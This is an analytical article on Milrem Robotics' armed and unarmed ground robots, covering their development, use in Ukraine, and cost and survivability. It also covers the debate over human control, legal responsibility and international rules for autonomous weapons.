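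This turret also changes HAVOC's role. Its cannon fires a 30 × 113 mm cartridge, which is weaker than the 30 × 173 mm round of the MK44 cannons that the UAE chose for its RCVs. *Milrem Robotics showcases robotic counter-UAS and combat systems for Eastern Flank defence* (Chomsky, 2026) reports that Milrem also sells a THeMIS with a 30 × 113 mm anti-drone gun, effective beyond 1,000 metres by the company's account. HAVOC also carries a jammer, missiles and better armour, but a buyer who mainly wants the gun can mount it on the THeMIS, which weighs under two tonnes. A full-power turret needs a larger vehicle, since the Kongsberg model from the Slovenian firing weighs about twice a THeMIS's maximum payload.

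Milrem expected live-firing trials of HAVOC in the second half of 2026, but no results were public by early December. Kemp (2026) reported in March, in *Milrem outlines plans for Havoc and Vector*, that the company hoped to have production versions of its new large vehicles ready before the end of the decade. HAVOC had no announced orders, although Väärsi had mentioned talks with interested countries the previous autumn.

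### The Type-X becomes Vector

Milrem's tracked vehicle has had several names, sometimes at once. The company called the improved design the Tracked Robotic Combat Vehicle, or T-RCV, and then Vector. At the time of IDEX in February 2025, Barone still used "Type-X", ERR News used "Tracked RCV" and Mönch's report on the UAE trials used "VECTOR". All three names refer to the same line of development. Kemp describes Vector as an improved version of the 2020 vehicle.

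The improvements are hard to identify from outside. The size and top speed that EDGE Group gives for the T-RCV match those of the original Type-X, and neither figure would reveal new electronics, a stronger drive or better software. The schedule suggests that much work remained. In June 2026 Väärsi told Shephard that Vector was in mobility tests, which were going "really well", and that the first batch would reach the UAE in 2029-30 (*Milrem expands partnerships as it outlines NATO eastern flank defence plans*, 2026).

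That is five or six years after the order, for a vehicle whose prototype began mobility tests in 2020. Väärsi described Vector as in its "delivery phase", but an army can't use the vehicles until they arrive. The wait also delays evidence that other buyers might want, because the UAE was supposed to find out how a unit of large robots works in practice. Väärsi said that some other countries wanted to buy a few Vectors, without naming them.

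### How Ukraine uses the THeMIS

Neither HAVOC nor Vector has a combat record, so the best evidence about Milrem's vehicles in a major war comes from the much smaller THeMIS. In September 2025, Ukraine was using 15 of them to move cargo and evacuate casualties, according to Army Technology. Milrem had just won a second contract, for what appeared to be more than 100. By March 2026 it had delivered 70 in all and expected to reach 150 by the end of the year, Kemp reports. The Netherlands is paying for more than 100, and Asia Pacific Defence Reporter describes a new assembly line there, from which the first vehicles were handed over in June.

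About 90% of the vehicles for Ukraine are the basic version for cargo and casualty evacuation, a company official told Kemp, although units can modify them after delivery. This strongly suggests that Ukraine most needs ground robots for these two jobs. Soldiers who carry ammunition forward or wounded comrades back are exposed to drones along the whole route, and a slow, unarmed robot can take over much of that work. If its radio link fails, the army may lose a load of water, whereas an armed robot that loses its link halfway through an attack leaves infantry without covering fire.

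Ukraine's own manufacturers also concentrate on small, expendable robots that are easier to hide. Armed versions exist, and Clayton expected the number of THeMIS vehicles in the fire-support role to grow. At Eurosatory, Milrem showed one with a Ukrainian remote weapon station. But Shephard's *Armed UGVs make an impact and become a mature reality*, from November 2026, found that armies had adopted armed ground robots more slowly than armed drones, and that few procurement programmes had succeeded despite the industry's enthusiasm.

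Kemp reports that two of the THeMIS vehicles in Ukraine are believed to be out of service, one because an FPV drone destroyed it. Two out of 70 is under 3%, but this is weak evidence of good protection because most of the 70 had been in the country for only a few months, and Milrem has not published how many hours they spent near the front. If both losses came from the first 15 vehicles, the loss rate for that group was 13%. Losses among supply robots are also a poor guide to the survival of an armed vehicle, which must stay in view of the enemy while it shoots.

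Milrem has responded with more protection. Clayton said that new vehicles for Ukraine would carry soft armour against fragments from 155 mm shells. Barton (2026) reports in *Milrem and Frontline integrating UGV with C-UAV shotgun* that the company is also working with Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian firm, on a mount with four shotguns to shoot down drones at short range.

### The dispute over cost and survival

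In 2025 the US Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, which had been the largest for vehicles of this kind. Army leaders argued that the vehicle was too expensive when a cheap drone could destroy it. The same round of cuts ended the M10 Booker, a crewed light tank, so the Army was not choosing crewed vehicles over robots. The cancellation was still a setback for Milrem, because an American purchase would have encouraged other armies to buy large robots.

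A simple calculation illustrates the Army's objection. HAVOC has no published price, but the Emirati order suggests something like $6 million for a tracked RCV. If an attack drone costs $1,000, the robot's defences stop nine drones out of ten and five hits disable the vehicle, the attacker needs about 50 drones. They would cost $50,000, less than 1% of the vehicle's price. If the defences stop 99 out of 100, the attacker needs about 500 drones, which would cost $500,000, still less than a tenth of the vehicle's price.

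But the same calculation would also rule out an IFV, which Milrem says costs more and which has people inside. Price ratios also leave out what the vehicle achieves before the enemy destroys it. Fifty drones need pilots and time, and drones sent against a robot can't attack the infantry at the same time. It is therefore more useful to compare HAVOC with other ways of doing the same job, such as a crewed IFV, several small armed robots, or drones and artillery with no gun vehicle.

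HAVOC has advantages over small robots. An autocannon can keep defenders under cover for minutes, which an attack drone that explodes once cannot do. At 50 km/h, HAVOC would also cross ground watched by drones in less than half the time a THeMIS would take. EDGE Group lists Level 3 protection against bullets and shell fragments, enough to stop armour-piercing rifle rounds, but only Level 1 against mines. Neither rating covers the shaped charges that many FPV drones carry, which focus an explosion into a jet that cuts through armour.

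Jamming may matter as much as armour. Army Recognition reports that experience in Ukraine led Milrem to strengthen HAVOC's radio links, and Barone gives the antenna a range of up to 40 km. Such figures should be treated with caution, because the Uran-9's control range proved short in Syria. Milrem has published no control range for HAVOC among buildings or under jamming. If the range proves short, the operators would have to come close to the fighting in their own vehicle, which enemy drones would also target.

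One large armed robot, the US Marine Corps' coastal defence vehicle, is nevertheless heading for full-rate production. The vehicle, which Shephard mentions in its November article, is a driverless truck that launches anti-ship missiles. It can fire from far away and then hide, so it avoids most of the dangers a wingman faces. Its progress shows that armies will buy large armed robots, but offers little support for sending one to the edge of a village to exchange fire with defenders.

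### A robotic zone from Finland to Poland

Milrem responded in 2026 by proposing to use the robots for defence. Before Eurosatory, it published a concept for NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, an effort to strengthen the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Milrem Robotics presents a solution for robotised Eastern Flank defence* (2026), which reproduces the company's text, describes a zone along the border from Finland to Poland where robots would meet an attack before soldiers do.

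In peacetime, ground robots, drones and existing sensors would watch the zone. If an attack seemed likely, robots would leave protected positions, set up defences and prepare the ground. Milrem's command system, ARCOS, would coordinate THeMIS vehicles furthest forward and HAVOCs for the heavier fighting. The robots would use direct fire and anti-drone weapons while conventional long-range weapons struck the formations behind. Väärsi said the robots would "absorb losses, and buy time for decision-making" while crewed forces mobilised.

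HAVOC is better suited to defence than to the attacking role Milrem originally planned for the Type-X. A defending army can map the ground in advance, choose hiding places and set up radio relays or cables, which removes some of the hardest problems of navigation and control. The robots also need to hold their ground only until soldiers arrive. However, the proposal to give much of the initial fighting to "autonomous battle groups" makes the rules for human approval of fire more urgent.

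With a missile range of 2 km in each direction, one HAVOC could protect at most 4 km of border from drones. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 km long, so an unbroken line there would take about 335 vehicles, not counting reserves or vehicles under repair. A real force would concentrate its vehicles at roads and crossings and rely on other weapons elsewhere. In its text, Milrem promises lower costs for NATO countries but gives no price or number of vehicles, so the promise can't be checked.

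In April 2026 Estonia, Milrem's home country, cancelled a €500 million purchase of new CV90s in favour of air defence and unmanned systems (Fiorenza, 2026, *Estonia cancels CV90 MkIV IFV procurement plans*). It set aside about €100 million to modernise its existing CV90s and asked the commander of its armed forces to propose a use for the remaining money, about €400 million. Estonia has not announced that it will spend any of this on HAVOCs. The cancellation removed some of the new IFVs that a robotic wingman would have accompanied, although the other countries in the joint CV90 project had not announced that they were leaving.

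Milrem's latest deals point towards its smaller products. In October 2026 the Australian arm of South Korea's Hanwha bought a THeMIS and agreed to market the model locally, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026). The agreement includes an option to fit Milrem's driving kit to Hanwha's vehicles, such as the crewed Redback IFV. An army could then add some self-driving ability to armoured vehicles that still carry infantry, without buying a separate fleet of large robots.

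## The dispute over human control and responsibility, 2019 to 2026

Campaigners were asking Milrem about human control of its armed robots before the company had revealed a large one. In November 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a survey of the arms industry. PAX asked 50 companies whether they were working on lethal autonomous weapons or key components for them, and whether they had a policy against contributing to such weapons. The questionnaire defined these as weapons that select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is a disputed standard, but roughly it means that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force.

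Eleven companies replied, and eight of those answered the questions. Slijper rated 30 of the 50 companies as "high concern", 16 as "medium concern" and four as "best practice". Milrem was one of the four, along with Leonardo, QinetiQ and Arquus. A company could earn the top rating by explaining clearly how it kept people in control, and the criteria did not include inspecting its software or contracts. The rating is therefore weak evidence about the Type-X, which Milrem revealed the following year.

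Slijper found that ground robots were becoming more autonomous, and that the THeMIS was attracting the most attention. It was still far from an autonomous weapon, since two soldiers had to operate it from within sight, at most 100 metres away. But Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and MBDA had fitted weapons to it. In September 2019 a team from Raytheon and Lockheed Martin fired Javelin anti-tank missiles from the Titan, a modified THeMIS that could take extra software to increase its autonomy.

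A Milrem spokesperson told Slijper that the company's own autonomy work covered only mobility, such as driving between waypoints and avoiding obstacles, so it was "simply not possible to autonomously target". The spokesperson added that Milrem chose partners who shared its values.

PAX wanted firmer commitments from companies. It asked them to promise publicly not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, to have an ethics committee assess each new project, and to make human control part of the design. It also wanted their contracts to bar customers and partners from using the technology in such weapons, and their employees to be free to raise concerns.

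### What Milrem promises

Milrem Robotics' *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions* has five principles: trustworthiness, quality of life and sustainability, meaningful human control, ethical partnerships, and the commitment of all stakeholders. Much of it is general, with passages on gender balance and climate change. The firmest part is a ban on developing "any system capable of firing a weapon without Meaningful Human Control". Milrem applies the ban to payloads as well as vehicles and demands the same commitment from its staff, clients and partners.

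The policy meets PAX's request for a public promise, but it doesn't define meaningful human control or mention an ethics committee, a contract clause or any penalty for a customer who breaks the rule. QinetiQ told PAX that its own policy ruled out firing "without human intervention". That sounds weaker but is easier to check, because it depends only on whether somebody pressed the button.

Väärsi's 2020 promise to keep a person in the loop was closer to QinetiQ's, but the division of work described in the same EDR Magazine interview makes that promise hard to keep. Milrem was responsible for the vehicle's mobility, while the turret's supplier and the customer decided on any autonomous modes in the turret. According to the article, the vehicle's and turret's sensors were also expected to become integrated. A camera that detects a person so the vehicle can avoid them could then send that person's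 position to the gun.

Milrem's promise is credible as a description of what the company builds, but it is a much weaker guarantee of what a finished vehicle will do in a customer's hands. If a customer asked the turret supplier for a mode that fires without approval, Milrem could refuse to fit the turret, forbid the mode in the sales contract, or build in a lock that cuts the firing circuit unless an operator's signal arrives. Neither the policy nor the interview mentions such a lock, and a contract is hard to enforce against an army that updates its turret software years later. Slijper's survey lists no statement from Kongsberg, which made the turret that the Type-X fired in 2022. Kongsberg may well have its own policy, but Milrem's promise is no substitute for one.

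### Who would answer for a wrong target

A remote turret can kill the wrong people even when a person approves every shot. In a hypothetical case, a Type-X is supporting an attack on a village when recognition software in its turret marks a warm vehicle behind a hedge as an armoured personnel carrier. The vehicle is a tractor pulling a trailer with a family on it. The gunner looks for three seconds, approves the target and fires.

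| | What they controlled | What they did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Gunner | Whether to fire | The software's error rate, the quality of the picture |
| Turret maker | The sights, the recognition software, how the screen shows a match | The order to attack, the gunner's training |
| Milrem | The vehicle, probably its data link, the decision to accept this turret | The turret's software, the order to attack |
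| Commander | The order, the rules for opening fire, the time and information the gunner had | Faults that the makers had not disclosed |

The gunner's approval is a poor safeguard if the software produces many false alerts. Suppose there are 10 enemy vehicles and 200 civilian ones around the village, and the software marks 90% of the enemy vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. The gunner then receives 19 alerts, 10 of them wrong. Although both cases have a human in the loop, a gunner who approves every alert would fire on 10 civilian vehicles, while one who catches nine errors in ten would fire on one.

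Most of the blame falls on the gunner if the gunner had a clear picture and time to study it. But a commander who allowed three seconds per target, or gave one gunner several robots to watch, would share it. If the turret maker knew that its software confused tractors with carriers and kept quiet, neither soldier could have allowed for the fault. Milrem's share looks smallest, though it would grow if a poor data link had blurred the trailer out of the picture.

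Pekarev, a researcher at the Estonian Military Academy, studied responsibility through six focus groups with 53 participants in all. Participants thought that the commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon should answer for unlawful killings. This approach usefully places responsibility on one person with real authority, but it works badly when a commander makes a reasonable decision based on false information from a hidden software fault. An honest mistake is also not usually a war crime, so there may be nobody to prosecute.

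Camilla Guldahl Cooper, who teaches operational law at the Norwegian Defence University College, is more hopeful. In Estonian World's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, Estonian-led study shows*, she argues that armies can use unmanned systems lawfully if people can trace how the machines reached their decisions. In the tractor case, investigators would need the video the gunner saw, the label the software assigned, the time of the approval and the commander's order. A remotely operated vehicle could record all of this, perhaps more easily than a crewed one, but the army and two companies might each hold a different part of the record.

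### Whether an empty vehicle makes force easier to use

Slijper also warned that weapons which allow attacks without risk to the attacker could make it easier to go to war. The warning was about autonomous weapons, but it also applies to a vehicle whose weapons are fired by remote control, because it too has no crew on board.

In January 2021, Väärsi said that replacing a lost robot is "purely a logistical nuance". In the same sentence, quoted by Army Technology, he promised a way to breach enemy positions "with minimal risk for own troops". A month later, the company contrasted the loss of a robot with the loss of "trained soldiers" in RoboticsTomorrow's *Milrem Robotics’ Type-X Robotic Combat Vehicle with John Cockerill’s CPWS II unveiled* (2021). The comparison is hard to object to, but a commander who has only a machine to lose has one less reason to call off a doubtful attack.

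Robotic combat vehicles probably lower the barrier to using force within a war more than the barrier to starting one. A Type-X unit still needs infantry in carriers and operators within radio range, so a government that sends one abroad still risks its soldiers' lives. An officer already in a war could send a robot towards a village on weak evidence, to see who shoots at it, more easily than he could send soldiers.

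The main reply is that fewer soldiers die. *UGVs Are Here to Enhance Soldiers, Not Replace Them* (Saxena, 2025) quotes Shepherd, Milrem's sales chief, as saying that the robots were there to keep soldiers "safer, faster, and more effective". A remote gunner can also hold fire when a threat is uncertain, because the worst result for the gunner is a lost robot. To survive, a crew inside a vehicle that sees a man lift a tube to his shoulder may have to shoot before finding out whether it is a missile or a drainpipe. The remote gunner's advantage shrinks when infantry are crossing open ground in front of that man, or when the army has too few robots to risk one.

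Both sides could be right. If patient gunners cut civilian deaths per attack by a third, but commanders ordered twice as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by a third. The total would fall only if attacks increased by less than half. No army has used large armed robots enough to provide real figures.

If robots defending NATO's eastern border took the first losses, as Milrem proposes, governments might have more time before they had to retaliate. But an attacker might also be more willing to shoot at machines, believing that nobody would go to war over them.

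### Idarand's case against a treaty

Campaigners want a binding treaty. In *Reining in Autonomous Weapons*, Idarand (2023) argues that such a treaty is unnecessary, politically unrealistic and technically difficult. Idarand, a former Estonian diplomat, wrote the paper for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, and he worries openly about how new rules would affect Estonia's robotics companies.

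The UN talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. Governments could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, partly because each definition serves somebody's interests. In 2018 China announced support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that have indiscriminate effects and operate outside human control for the whole task. Idarand points out that such weapons would already be illegal.

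He also argues that the law of war already applies to every weapon, and that democracies which restrain themselves could fall behind less scrupulous rivals. A treaty would also need credible verification, but it is very hard to prove afterwards whether the weapon or a remote operator chose the target. Idarand prefers codes of conduct, stronger legal reviews of new weapons and ethical standards for companies, and he cites Milrem's policy as an example.

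The objection that a treaty would be hard to verify applies to these vehicles, because a Type-X looks the same from outside whether a gunner or a computer is firing. But it applies equally to voluntary codes, including Milrem's own policy, which nobody outside the company can easily check. A treaty could at least oblige states to keep firing records and show them to inspectors. States could also negotiate a definition as part of the treaty, which weakens the objection that none exists.

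### What Estonians thought of armed ground robots

Idarand also reports a public-attitudes poll from iMUGS, a project to develop a standard European unmanned ground system. Milrem coordinated the €32.6 million project, according to a press release in CIMPLE's news collection. Wagner explains in *Initial Overview of the Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (IMUGS) Project* that the Estonian Military Academy took on the work on law, ethics and public attitudes. A maker of armed robots therefore led the project behind this research, although the academy did the work and many of the results are awkward for the industry.

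Pekarev's six focus groups, four in Estonian and two in Russian, were part of the same effort and met by video call in spring 2021. Participants watched a one-minute film in which a small armed robot fired at an enemy vehicle on a remote operator's command. Many wanted their own country to defend itself with such machines but would themselves rather face human soldiers than robots. That summer the researchers also interviewed 18 people in defence, most of them officers, and found the senior ones especially sceptical.

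The poll gave these results:

| Respondents' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Leaving life-and-death decisions to autonomous weapons is unacceptable | 89% |
| They do not trust machines to tell civilians from combatants | 85% |
| Trust in machines requires human supervision | 83% |
| Developing armed UGVs is acceptable under strict regulation | 60% |
| They support a ban on armed UGVs | 20% |
| They doubt that governments will reach an agreement | 77% |

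Idarand gives no sample size and notes that the data are not public. The 20% figure would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points with a random sample of 1,000 people, and about 8 points with 100. Either margin would be too small to explain the gap between 60% and 20%, but the figures could still be misleading if the sample was badly chosen.

Slijper cites an Ipsos poll in which 61% of people across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. This is compatible with the Estonian result, because Ipsos asked about machines that choose whom to kill, while the Estonian question allowed for strict rules. The social psychologist Wolfgang Wagner concludes in Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022) that most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only under constant human control. Väärsi promised something close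 to such control. But the 60% in the Estonian survey made their approval depend on strict regulation, which a company's own policy does not provide.

### EDGE and the "ethical partnerships" principle

Under its ethical partnerships principle, Milrem expects clients and partners to commit to its values. EDGE's purchase of a majority stake in 2023 raised the question of whether Milrem could expect the same of an owner.

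The criticism has centred on Russia. In December 2023 Milrem agreed with Ukrainian companies to explore building the THeMIS in Ukraine, including a combat version. In *Estonian military robot maker weighs production in Ukraine*, Gosselin-Malo (2024) pointed out that this could embarrass EDGE, because the UAE called itself neutral, kept close ties with Moscow and had received Vladimir Putin that month. A final decision would probably need Abu Dhabi's approval. Neither Milrem nor EDGE immediately answered Gosselin-Malo's questions.

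In September 2025, Shepherd told Saxena that Milrem's board, including EDGE, had "fully backed" the work in Ukraine and put support ahead of profit. This is the company's own account, but the deliveries are consistent with it, since Ukraine had 70 of the vehicles by March 2026. The fear that EDGE would cut off supplies has not come true so far. The new assembly line for these vehicles, however, is in the Netherlands, not Ukraine.

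Milrem's policy is supposed to require meaningful human control from its clients, but the Emirati government, which ordered the 20 tracked robots, also owns EDGE, Milrem's majority shareholder. Shepherd told Saxena that Milrem was designing HAVOC under a contract with EDGE too. If the UAE ever wanted a firing mode that the policy forbids, Milrem's managers would have to refuse their own majority owner. None of these accounts suggests that the UAE has asked for one. Slijper's rating doesn't address this conflict, because it predates the sale and didn't consider where companies export.

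### The rules after November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, so Idarand's doubts about a treaty are still partly justified.

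For now, a remote gunner has the same legal duties as one inside an IFV. Both must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful. These duties don't specify how clear the gunner's picture must be, how many robots one person may control or what records the army must keep.

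The new text may not settle those details either. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts a weapon as autonomous only if it picks and attacks its own targets. That definition excludes a Type-X whose gunner approves each target, even if the vehicle drives itself into position, and it would also exclude the tractor case. According to Idarand, Estonia proposed a broader approach that includes AI supplying the information about targets on which people base their decisions. That would cover the software that mistook the tractor for a personnel carrier.

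HAVOC's anti-drone role, which Shepherd described as the vehicle's most significant use, is harder to fit into the rules because a gunner may have only seconds to react. A mode that shot down incoming drones automatically would make HAVOC an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross definition, even though its targets would be machines. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint EU weapons research, excludes lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control only if they strike people. Milrem's policy has no exception for drones, so the company would have to either explain how people still controlled such a gun or not build it.

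The experts' text is due in late 2028, and Milrem expects to deliver the first Vectors to the UAE in 2029-30, so the rules could be ready before the vehicles. They would bind the UAE only if governments made them binding and the UAE accepted them.
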